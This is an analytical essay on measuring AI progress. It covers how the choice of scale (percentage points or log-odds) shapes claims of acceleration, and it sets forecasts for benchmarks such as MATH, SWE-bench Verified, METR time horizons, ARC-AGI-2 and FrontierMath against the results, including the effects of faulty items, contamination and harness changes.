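Suppose two groups of children average 10 and 20 points in kindergarten, and 60 and 75 in third grade. The gap grows from 10 points to 15. But if we take logarithms of the scores, and assume every child in a group has the same score, the gap shrinks from 0.69 to 0.22. Taking logarithms changes neither the children's answers nor the order of the groups. To say that the gap grew, we have to compare a difference near the bottom of the scale with one near the top, and claims of AI acceleration require the same kind of comparison.

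### Did the benchmarks create the speed-up?

Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, at about the time the trend changed. If the newer ones separate systems more sharply, scores will rise faster even if AI progress is steady. The index is meant to correct for this by estimating each benchmark's slope. But distinguishing faster progress from steeper benchmarks this way requires systems tested on both old and new benchmarks, and the assumption that all the curves have the same shape.

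By one estimate, benchmarks released since 2024 are about 1.5 times as steep on the index's scale as earlier ones. If AI progress also became 1.85 times as fast, the ratio in Epoch AI's two-line fit, the log-odds of the best systems on the benchmarks of their day rose about 2.8 times as fast as before. The table shows other ways to split that 2.8-fold increase between steeper benchmarks and faster AI progress.

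| Steepness of new benchmarks relative to old | Implied speed-up of AI progress |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.8 times |
| 1.5 | 1.85 times |
| 2.0 | 1.4 times |
| 2.8 | None |

The third row is plausible. The fitting method penalizes extreme slopes, which makes them look more alike, and without the penalty the new benchmarks come out about twice as steep as the old ones. This rough calculation suggests that errors in the slopes could explain a substantial part of the acceleration, though the new benchmarks would have to be almost three times as steep to explain all of it.

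The mix of skills may matter as much as the slopes. Suppose reasoning always improves by 14 points a year and other skills by 6. An index that gives reasoning a weight of 30% rises by 8.4 points a year, and one that gives it 90% rises by 13.2. If newer benchmarks test mostly mathematics and programming, an index can therefore seem to accelerate even though no skill is improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* estimates ability separately for fields such as mathematics and software engineering, and shows that a model's score depends on which benchmarks are included.

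The same explanation might apply to METR's horizons. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. A long task requires many correct steps, so small differences between systems may have larger effects on the long tasks. If so, the horizon and the ECI would share a flaw, and their agreement about 2024 would be weaker evidence than it seems.

The 33 systems in Epoch AI's table of METR results provide a partial test. The logarithm of the horizon and the average score have a correlation of 0.98, so the horizon is close to a rescaled score. But the relationship bends. Each doubling of the horizon added about 3 points to the score between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, and about 7 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This affects the size of the acceleration:

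| Measure | Yearly gain, GPT-3 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yearly gain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7.9 points | 18.9 points | 2.4 times |
| Horizon in doublings | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 times |
| Horizon in minutes | 4.6 | 189 | 41 times |

Even two scales with a correlation of 0.98 can give quite different accelerations. But the timing doesn't fit the idea that the move from short to long tasks caused the break. The bend lies between GPT-3.5's score of 21% and GPT-4's 36%, so the best systems had passed it by March 2023, about a year before the horizon trend changed.

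However, Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so a small gain in ability within this range produces a large gain in horizon. The record horizons of 2023 and most of 2024 were in this range. Correcting for this effect would make the earlier progress look slower and the later acceleration larger.

WeirdML's steady trend is harder to interpret. Its shallow slope makes gains harder to see through the noise, but it can't explain the lack of acceleration, because it shrinks the gains before and after a break by the same factor. The trend is consistent with either a real acceleration limited to certain skills or an apparent one caused by changing benchmarks.

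Comparing developers could help to separate a change in the scale's units from a change in AI progress itself. If the units change at a certain level of ability, every developer should seem to speed up on reaching that level, whenever it gets there. If progress itself changed, developers at different levels should speed up at about the same time. Late developers can copy methods that others had to invent, which would complicate the comparison.

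Epoch AI's conclusion is defensible in the units of its own model. Given the logistic link and the fitted slopes, the best systems' log-odds on a benchmark of fixed slope have been rising faster since 2024. This result is directly useful for predicting benchmark scores. Epoch AI also says that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check automatically, because its three accelerating metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that intelligence or general ability has been growing faster.

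### Claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims about AI progress remain true on every increasing scale of ability, and others depend on the units.

| Claim | True on every increasing scale? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 is more able than GPT-4 | Yes |
| A system as able as GPT-5 should score a certain percentage on a benchmark | Yes, if the link changes with the scale |
| AI passed a given system's level on a certain date | Yes |
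| One developer is six months behind another | Yes |
| The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the jump before it | No |
| One system is twice as able as another | No |
| Ability is growing faster than it used to | No |

These answers concern only the scale, so a claim marked "yes" can still be wrong because of noise, leaked questions or a poor choice of benchmarks.

Dates allow speed to be compared without equal units. In Epoch AI's table, almost a year passed before any system beat GPT-4's estimated ability, but only about four months before one beat o1's. This comparison is the same on any scale that keeps the systems in the same order. It has two weaknesses. Companies that release frequent small upgrades will break records more often than companies that save up their improvements, and Epoch AI's uncertainty about GPT-4 is larger than the margin by which Claude 3 Opus beat it.

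Comparing models of equal ability also avoids the problem. Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched an earlier one's ability with less training compute. Their median estimate was that the compute required falls about tenfold each year, although individual estimates ranged from twofold to 400-fold.

No score on the index marks the ability to do a particular job, so that ability has to be tested separately. *Our latest work*, from Epoch AI, reports that in November 2026 the organization tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the ECI.

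## Forecasts and what happened

People usually answer questions about growth over time, such as when an AI system will meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee, by extending a fitted curve. Enough old forecasts of this kind now exist to compare with the results.

### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

If a quantity grows logistically, its value at time t is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where L is the ceiling, m is the date of the midpoint and k sets the speed. Well before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so dropping the 1 changes little:

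y ≈ L·e^(k(t − m)) = (L·e^(−km))·e^(kt)

This is exponential growth. Early data can determine k and the product L·e^(−km), but not L and m separately. Doubling the ceiling L and moving the midpoint m later by (ln 2)/k gives almost the same early values. In the table, k and L·e^(−km) are both 1.

| Year | Ceiling 100, midpoint at 4.6 years | Ceiling 1,000, midpoint at 6.9 years | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
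| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 35 | 52 | 55 |
| 6 | 80 | 287 | 403 |
| 8 | 97 | 749 | 2,981 |

The percentage by which a logistic curve falls below the exponential that matches its early growth is exactly the percentage of its ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% lower. METR's time horizon estimates are far too uncertain for anyone to detect a gap that small.

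Benchmark accuracy has a roughly known ceiling, which leaves only k and m to estimate, but low scores are noisy. If the best system gets 2% on a 100-item benchmark one year and 4% the next, a straight line through the log-odds reaches 50% after another 4.5 years. If the second year's system had answered two more items correctly, the line would reach 50% after another 2.4 years.

### MATH

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and accuracy rose only from 5.4% to 6.9%. Assuming that accuracy is linear in the logarithm of model size, they estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, the score of a student they tested who didn't like mathematics.

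The GPT-2 scores are enough to reproduce this estimate. Accuracy rose by about 1.3 points per tenfold increase in size, so the remaining 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases. A straight line through the same two end points on a log-odds scale gives about 10¹⁹ parameters, which is 16 orders of magnitude lower, but a model with that many parameters would still have been impossible to build.

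Both calculations assume that nothing changes except size. Hendrycks and colleagues understood this, and concluded that progress would need better algorithms. These soon arrived, and in June 2022 Google's Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion (about 5×10¹¹) parameters. Google had given it extra training on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and taken the most common answer from many attempts. Taking the most common answer added almost 17 points, while making the model nearly nine times larger added about 7. In 2021, writing out a solution first had made models less accurate, so the trend at the time could not have been used to predict how much it would later help.

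Forecasters who weren't tied to a formula also did badly. In August 2021, a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind forecast a score of 12.7% on MATH for June 2022. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reviews the contest, which Steinhardt's research group had organized. Steinhardt, who also co-wrote MATH, had thought that the forecasters expected too much progress. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, later made a forecast for 2026, and Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

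Steinhardt notes that Google published the result on the day the contest ended, so the error would have been smaller if the contest had ended a day earlier. The forecasters overestimated progress on another test, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

The next year's forecasts were better. A straight line through the scores of 6.9% in March 2021 and 50.3% in June 2022 reaches 83% by June 2023, and a logistic curve through the same scores reaches 88%. Steinhardt assumed that progress would slow after such a large jump, and gave a median of 73%. The result was 69.6%. Here the logistic curve did worse than the straight line because its slope came from a single burst of new methods. Steinhardt came closer than either curve by judging how often such bursts happen.

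### Three benchmarks for AI agents

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested their methods on old data before using them. Their one-step method fits a logistic curve directly to the best scores:

score = σ(ax + b)

where x is either release date or the logarithm of training compute. The two-step method first predicts a measure of general ability, z, with a straight line, then converts it to a score:

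z = cx + d

score = σ(ez + f)

For z, they tried the first principal component of benchmark scores, which Ruan and colleagues had also used, and Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives score = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is again a logistic curve in x. Both methods therefore predict the same shape, but they use different data to set its slope. The one-step method uses only models that held the record on the benchmark. The two-step method fits the straight line to the models with record values of z, and the logistic curve to every model with a score.

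Pimpale and colleagues back-tested the methods on 38 models, divided into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the best models on six benchmarks.

| Method | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
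| One step | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Two steps, using Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Two steps, using the principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The real forecasts used release date and Elo because developers had mostly stopped publishing training compute and many models lacked the scores needed to calculate the principal component. The back-test was much easier because some of its test periods lasted only two months, while the real forecasts, made in February 2025, were for January 2026.

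The paper makes two forecasts for most benchmarks because scores depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the effort put into the prompts, tools and other software around a model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with the paper's simple setup and 62% with the best public one. The main forecasts for this benchmark were 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high, although the paper also gives them as 55% and 85%.

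Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people who took an online survey about a year earlier. Cybench consists of cybersecurity contest problems. RE-Bench consists of AI research problems from METR, and a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline.

| Benchmark | Curve, low elicitation | Curve, high elicitation | Survey median | Result |
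|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The high-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench Verified was six points too high, well within the error in the back-test. The forecast for Cybench was 16 points too low. On RE-Bench, the curve predicted a score of 1 around December 2026, about a year later than it happened, although the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. The RE-Bench result is less certain than the others because it covers only five of the seven problems.

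The low-elicitation forecasts were also too low. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified, 23 points more than the forecast, on a February 2026 leaderboard reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison. The leaderboard gives each model little more than a command line. The gap is probably due in large part to reasoning models, which do well even in a simple setup. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it didn't account for the extra computation such models use.

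The survey did better than the curve on RE-Bench and slightly worse on the other two. Some respondents also reasoned from an S-curve and expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly through the steep part to about 90%. Others expected low published scores on Cybench because they thought companies would be reluctant to report strong hacking skills. That consideration, which a curve fitted to past scores would leave out, made the forecasts worse in this case.

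### A ceiling that moved

Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100% for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped relying on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI reviewed the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of those problems had tests that rejected working solutions.

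Together, those figures imply that at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty. If no model could pass the faulty tests, the ceiling would be about 84%, and a forecast of 87% could not come true. The gain from 74.9% to 80.9% is 0.35 in log-odds, but correcting for that ceiling would raise it to 1.25.

Later scores went far above 84%. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on 1 September 2026. Epoch AI had already doubted that faulty problems explained the 80.9%, because 87% of the problems Epoch had tested had been solved by at least one model. One explanation for the higher scores is that the models had seen the solutions. OpenAI found that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, with its problems and answers getting into training data. A model that remembers the official solution may pass a test that rejects other correct answers.

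Scores can also change when organizations change how they run the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, scores improved significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its software and raised the limits on how much text models could use. In a curve fitted to scores from before and after that change, the gain from the upgrade would look like AI progress.

Pimpale and colleagues also predicted that the best score would reach 90% around March 2026. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list compiled from other sources, gives 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, and 93.9% for Claude Mythos, which METR added to its chart in May. The date was therefore about right, but by then a 90% score was much weaker evidence of programming ability than it would have been in February 2025.

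### A sigmoid through METR's horizons

Time horizons have no natural ceiling, so a logistic curve fitted to them runs into the identification problem directly. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani released *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* A version for ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. They took the 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and fitted

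horizon = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The midpoint came out at 6 June 2025, which they took as evidence that growth might already be slowing. METR had also tried a sigmoid, but its midpoint was far in the future.

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. The record horizon was 59 minutes in February 2025 and 137 minutes in August, so the curve's height at its midpoint in early June must have been roughly 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

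AI systems had already passed that ceiling when the preprint came out. METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the fit, at 289 minutes. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with about 12 hours. Even the lowest estimates of its horizon given earlier, about seven hours, are twice the ceiling. An exponential starting at GPT-5's 137 minutes, with METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time, would have given about four hours for February, which is also too low but much closer.

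The sigmoid fitted the 15 models very well, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But these errors are measured in minutes, while METR chose its curve to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A 20% error is 1 minute on a 5-minute horizon and 30 minutes on a 150-minute one, so after squaring, the second error counts 900 times as much. The comparison therefore depends mostly on the few newest models, whose horizons happened to lie near a straight line during 2025. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

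Their second model separates a system's base abilities from its reasoning:

horizon = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

Here b and r are logistic curves over release date, and r applies only to models trained to reason. The idea is that a new technology can take over as an old one levels off, so the product keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last technology passes its midpoint. Growth then stops unless someone finds another technology. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which all the technologies improve equally fast and their midpoints are evenly spaced.

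In that simplified case, growth should slow each time a technology passes its midpoint. But METR's trend sped up in 2024, the year the fitted curve for base abilities passed its midpoint, on 21 November. The fitted model can account for this only because reasoning has a separate slope and can improve faster.

The midpoint for reasoning was 6 June 2026, so r can at most double from that date. Because b had already passed its midpoint, it must grow by less than a factor of two, and the longest horizon should never reach four times its June value. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach that limit by February 2027. METR's November update described some capabilities as still growing exponentially, but November was too early to test the limit.

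Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Their single sigmoid did illustrate that fragility, since it fitted the past better than the exponential but failed on the next model. But the sigmoid gives little reason to expect a plateau. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticized METR's statistical method in October 2026, did not challenge the exponential trend.

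### Four trajectories that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates abilities, task difficulties and growth together in a Bayesian item response model, and tries four paths for ability over time. If ability follows a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. On the quadratic path, the horizon grows faster than exponentially. The power-law path allows faster or slower growth than exponential, although the fit favored faster growth. The fourth path is an S-curve with a ceiling.

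All four predicted left-out results about equally well. The table shows when each path reaches a 50% horizon of one month and when it reaches one of 125 years. The post connects the 125-year horizon with AI Futures' forecasts of automated programming.

| Path of ability | One month | 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
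| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never | |

The straight line and the quadratic differ by 10 months on the first date and two and a half years on the second. Judging by the straight line's interval alone, the 125-year mark is very unlikely to come before June 2031, but the quadratic, which fits the data just as well, puts it in 2029. The intervals are also too narrow because the model treats the human task times as exact.

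The post also includes a fit of a path that reaches infinity at a finite date. The fitted date was almost the same as the one assumed beforehand, so the data contained practically no information about the date.

A METR researcher replied that the post had used only recent models, and that results going back to GPT-2 would probably favor the straight line or a slightly faster power law. The author then added the older models, but the paths still fitted about equally well. The longer record also has a visible bend, which none of the four smooth paths fits well. If the rate of progress changed partway through, older results may be of little help in choosing between the paths.

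### The dispute over 80% horizons

The post's tenfold reduction of METR's 80% horizons depends on what "80% success" means. It can mean an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length (the post's "typical" definition) or on a task picked at random from all tasks of that length (its "marginal" definition).

Suppose a system has an 80% chance of success on a typical one-hour task, but half of one-hour tasks are 3 log-odds units easier than that and half are 3 units harder. Its chance is 99% on the easier tasks and 17% on the harder ones, for an average of 58%. The harder tasks lower the average much more than the easier ones raise it, because success can't exceed 100%. When the chance on a typical task is 50%, the two effects cancel, so both definitions give the same 50% horizon.

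The post's author originally took METR's figure to be the typical one. The METR researcher replied that METR's logistic curve includes every attempt on tasks of a given length, easy or hard, so its 80% point is closer to the marginal figure. The author accepted that METR's figure wasn't typical but doubted that it was marginal. For what the researcher thought was Opus 4.5, the three estimates were about 110 minutes (typical), 42 minutes (METR) and 5 minutes (marginal).

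A statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal definition was right. But his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while the post's were many times shorter. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose length is only an expert's guess. If an expert guesses that a four-hour task takes one hour, the task looks extremely hard for its length, and the post's model treats this as real variation in difficulty. He had handled such tasks separately. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them.

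The factor of ten is therefore doubtful, although the distinction between typical and marginal horizons is sound. The distinction matters more for judging what a system can do today than for forecasting, because using marginal instead of typical horizons delays the forecasts in the post's tables by only 10 to 20 months.

### Predicting Opus 4.6 from other benchmarks

METR takes a while to test a new model, so forecasters sometimes estimate the model's time horizon from scores that are already public. In February 2026, one forecaster tried this for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. He added four recent benchmarks to Epoch AI's index, estimated each model's ability, and fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of METR's horizon, using only eight models.

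It matched the two newest models in the data well, but its estimate for Opus 4.6 was far higher than the average of 7.9 hours that his Twitter followers had predicted. The estimate was high mainly because of one excellent score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. He suspected that Anthropic had published the benchmarks on which its model did best, so he lowered his own forecast to about 8.7 hours.

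Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores, including an even better one on ARC-AGI-2. Refitting the index lowered that benchmark's estimated difficulty, and Opus 4.6 fell slightly below GPT-5.3-Codex, although neither model had changed. The hardest benchmarks had so few scores that adding one new model could reverse the order of two others.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The followers' average and the forecaster's own estimate were too low, but well inside METR's wide confidence interval, so the result can't show which method was better. Other forecasters also forecast too low that winter. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January forecast of the 50% horizon for the year seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

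### Tasks still at zero

The forecasts so far were based on data that included at least some successes. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do at a basic level, but a poor one for tasks it can't do at all. A straight line through scores near zero might put full marks decades or centuries away, as the line for MATH did in effect. A logistic curve doesn't solve this, because a curve with any midpoint far enough in the future will fit a run of zeros.

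Erdil gives the example of a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table mentioned neither programming nor mathematics, so someone who extended the trends of that time wouldn't have considered them. He makes the same criticism of a 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. He thinks that estimate would be reasonable if future AI were just a better version of current language models.

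The survey of 2025 forecasts is a partial counterexample. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when the survey opened, the median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. However, OpenAI's o3 raised the score to 24% while the survey was still open, so many respondents may have known that progress had begun. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the score started at 24.5%, the median forecast was 60%, and the result was 72.6%.

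For tasks at zero, Erdil proposes starting from the human brain, which proves that a learning system with limited computing power can do them. He thinks developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but lack a good enough learning algorithm. He assumes that the total computation needed to find one is between about 10³⁰ FLOP, his upper estimate of what people have used so far, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. If every factor of ten in that range is equally likely, and the total people have used grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is 3 in 15, or 20%. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the chance should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

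This method avoids fitting a curve to zeros, but its result depends heavily on the assumed range. With an upper limit of 10³⁶ FLOP, the same calculation would give 50% before any adjustment.

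## Two recent benchmark curves read in points and in log-odds

The best scores on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% or less to above 95% within a year and a half, so they cross the whole range in which the linear and logistic models disagree. ARC-AGI-2 is the set of abstract puzzles that distorted the forecast for Opus 4.6, and Tier 4 contains FrontierMath's hardest problems. Measured in percentage points, progress slowed on ARC-AGI-2 and sped up on Tier 4.

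### ARC-AGI-2

A leading system scored 3.0% in May 2025, and the record reached 84.6% in February 2026. In *Results*, the benchmark's owner, ARC Prize, lists later scores of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, 95.0% for GPT-6 on 2 September and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November.

| Period | Accuracy | Points a month | Log-odds | Log-odds a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 to February 2026 | 3.0% to 84.6% | 9.1 | −3.48 to 1.70 | 0.58 |
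| February to July 2026 | 84.6% to 92.5% | 1.6 | 1.70 to 2.51 | 0.16 |
| July to November 2026 | 92.5% to 95.8% | 0.8 | 2.51 to 3.13 | 0.14 |

After February, the pace fell by a factor of nearly 6 in points and about 3.5 in log-odds, so the slowdown is smaller under the logistic model but still present. The two readings differ more after July, when the pace halved in points but hardly changed in log-odds.

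The slowdown in points was bound to happen however fast AI was improving. Only 15.4 points were left in February, and at 9.1 points a month they would have run out in less than two months.

The slowdown in log-odds wasn't inevitable, but it depends on assuming that a unit of log-odds represents the same improvement at 3% as at 90%. A puzzle counts as solved only if every square of the answer is right, so the formula pⁿ may suit this benchmark better than a symmetric curve. If each puzzle takes 20 equally hard steps, the log-odds of success on one step rose by 0.35 a month in the first period and 0.15 in the second, a slowdown by a factor of 2.3.

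The size of the slowdown also depends on the choice of dates. According to ARC Prize, the top verified commercial model scored 37.6% in December 2025. Log-odds rose by about 0.4 a month up to then and by about 1.1 a month over the next two months. Progress after February was seven times slower than in those two months, but less than three times slower than in the months before them.

Even a real slowdown on ARC-AGI-2 wouldn't show that AI progress in general had slowed. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier. That is about 15 points a year, close to the 15.5 that Epoch AI found for April 2024 to December 2025. The index also uses a logistic link, but it doesn't depend on a single benchmark near its ceiling.

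### FrontierMath Tier 4

The best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025. Google's AI co-mathematician reached 48% in May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September. Progress was about three times as fast between the second and third scores as between the first and second, whether measured in points or in log-odds.

But the test changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post that relies partly on a secondary leaderboard, gives scores for the same systems before and after the revision. The AI co-mathematician went from 48% to 75.6%, and GPT-5.5 went from 35.4% to 72.5%. So more than half of the 50-point rise between May and September probably came from the revision.

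It would be fairer to compare all three scores on the new version. Nobody seems to have rerun the July 2025 system on it, but if that system's 5% had risen in the same proportion as the AI co-mathematician's score, it would have been about 8%.

| Measure | Monthly gain, July 2025 to May 2026 | Monthly gain, May to September 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, as published | 4.3 | 12.4 | 2.9 |
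| Log-odds, as published | 0.29 | 0.95 | 3.3 |
| Points, on the new version | 6.8 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Log-odds, on the new version | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.8 |

The speed-up disappears in points and shrinks by almost half in log-odds. If the correction had instead added the same amount of log-odds to both scores, the July 2025 score would be 15% and the last ratio 2.2.

These figures are rough. Digital Applied warns that the AI co-mathematician scored 48% without the computation limits that applied to other models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that one of those limits, on how much text a model could use, rose tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it. In January 2026, Epoch AI also fixed its grading of one Tier 4 problem and the wording of another, and adjusted several models' scores.

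### How much the last few answers count

If a system has a true accuracy of p on n independent items, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(p(1 − p)/n). At that point log-odds rise by 1/(p(1 − p)) for each unit of accuracy. Multiplying the two gives

standard error of the log-odds = 1 / √(n·p(1 − p))

Near the ceiling, n·p(1 − p) is approximately the number of wrong answers. The standard error of the log-odds is therefore about 0.5 for a system with four wrong answers and about 1 for a system with one, however long the test is. Near the floor, the same is true of right answers.

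The new Tier 4 has 43 problems, but two are public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41. A score of 97.6% matches 40 out of 41. In the table from OpenAI's announcement, which the software company Vellum reproduces, two other models score 87.8% and 73.2%, or 36 and 30 out of 41.

| Right answers out of 41 | Accuracy | Log-odds | Standard error | Monthly gain in log-odds since May |
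|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 92.7% | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 39 | 95.1% | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 97.6% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 41 | 100% | Infinite | Undefined | Infinite |

The log-odds would be nearly the same on all 43 problems, at 3.0 for 41 right answers, 3.7 for 42 and infinite for 43. With two more mistakes, Astra's score would have implied no speed-up, and with one fewer mistake it would have implied an infinite one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and describes the benchmark as saturated. This is fair, because a 95% confidence interval for Astra's true accuracy runs from 87% to 99.9%, or from 1.9 to 7.4 in log-odds.

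Analysts sometimes avoid infinite log-odds by adding half a right answer and half a wrong one to every score. A perfect score of 41 out of 41 then has log-odds of 4.4. Adding a whole answer of each kind instead gives 3.7, so the value depends more on the adjustment than on the model.

Repeated runs show the noise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the original set's 48 private problems in each of two runs, but only four problems were the same. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% on those Epoch AI had held back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* doesn't treat this 30-point gap as statistically significant.

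ARC Prize's scores for ARC-AGI-2 use 120 puzzles, so the standard errors are smaller, at 0.35 for the July score and 0.46 for the November one. The pace fell from 0.58 to 0.16 after February, a drop more than three times its standard error, so luck is unlikely to explain it. The gain since July is only four puzzles. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows that the model's results differed on 11 of 120 public puzzles when ARC Prize changed only its reasoning effort. The data therefore can't show whether progress slowed further after July.

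### Ceilings set by faulty items

Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems because they had errors. If no system could get credit for those problems, the highest possible score was 62%, and the AI co-mathematician's 48% was 77% of that, close to the 75.6% it got on the new version. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 57%, well below the 72.5% it got on the new version, so the lower ceiling may not fully explain the higher scores. According to Digital Applied, early human reviews suggested that about 5% of FrontierMath problems needed correcting, but a later AI-assisted audit found errors in 42%.

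OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how such errors arise. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of them, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, and 5.1% had other faults. Three experts had already checked each problem before the benchmark came out in 2024.

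These 59.4% are about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which gives the ceiling of 84%. But the ceiling isn't the same for every model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description left out, apparently because the model remembered the software's release notes. If all 31 were among the 82 faulty problems, the ceiling for GPT-5.2 was about 90%. With that ceiling, the rise in the best score from 74.9% to 80.9% is 0.59 in log-odds, about half as much as with a ceiling of 84%.

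OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

The ceiling of ARC-AGI-2 is probably higher. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public independently solved each puzzle. Even so, if just three of the 120 puzzles were faulty, the monthly gain in log-odds would be 0.21 between February and July and 0.26 between July and November, so progress would have sped up slightly instead of levelling off. Scores on the older ARC-AGI-1 may already have reached their ceiling. In ARC Prize's table, ten models from three developers score exactly 98.5% on it, although their ARC-AGI-2 scores range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

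### Scores that depend on the harness

A harness is the software that gives a model its tasks, passes on its answers and controls what information the model keeps between steps. A better harness can raise accuracy without any change to the model, as happened when Epoch AI upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified.

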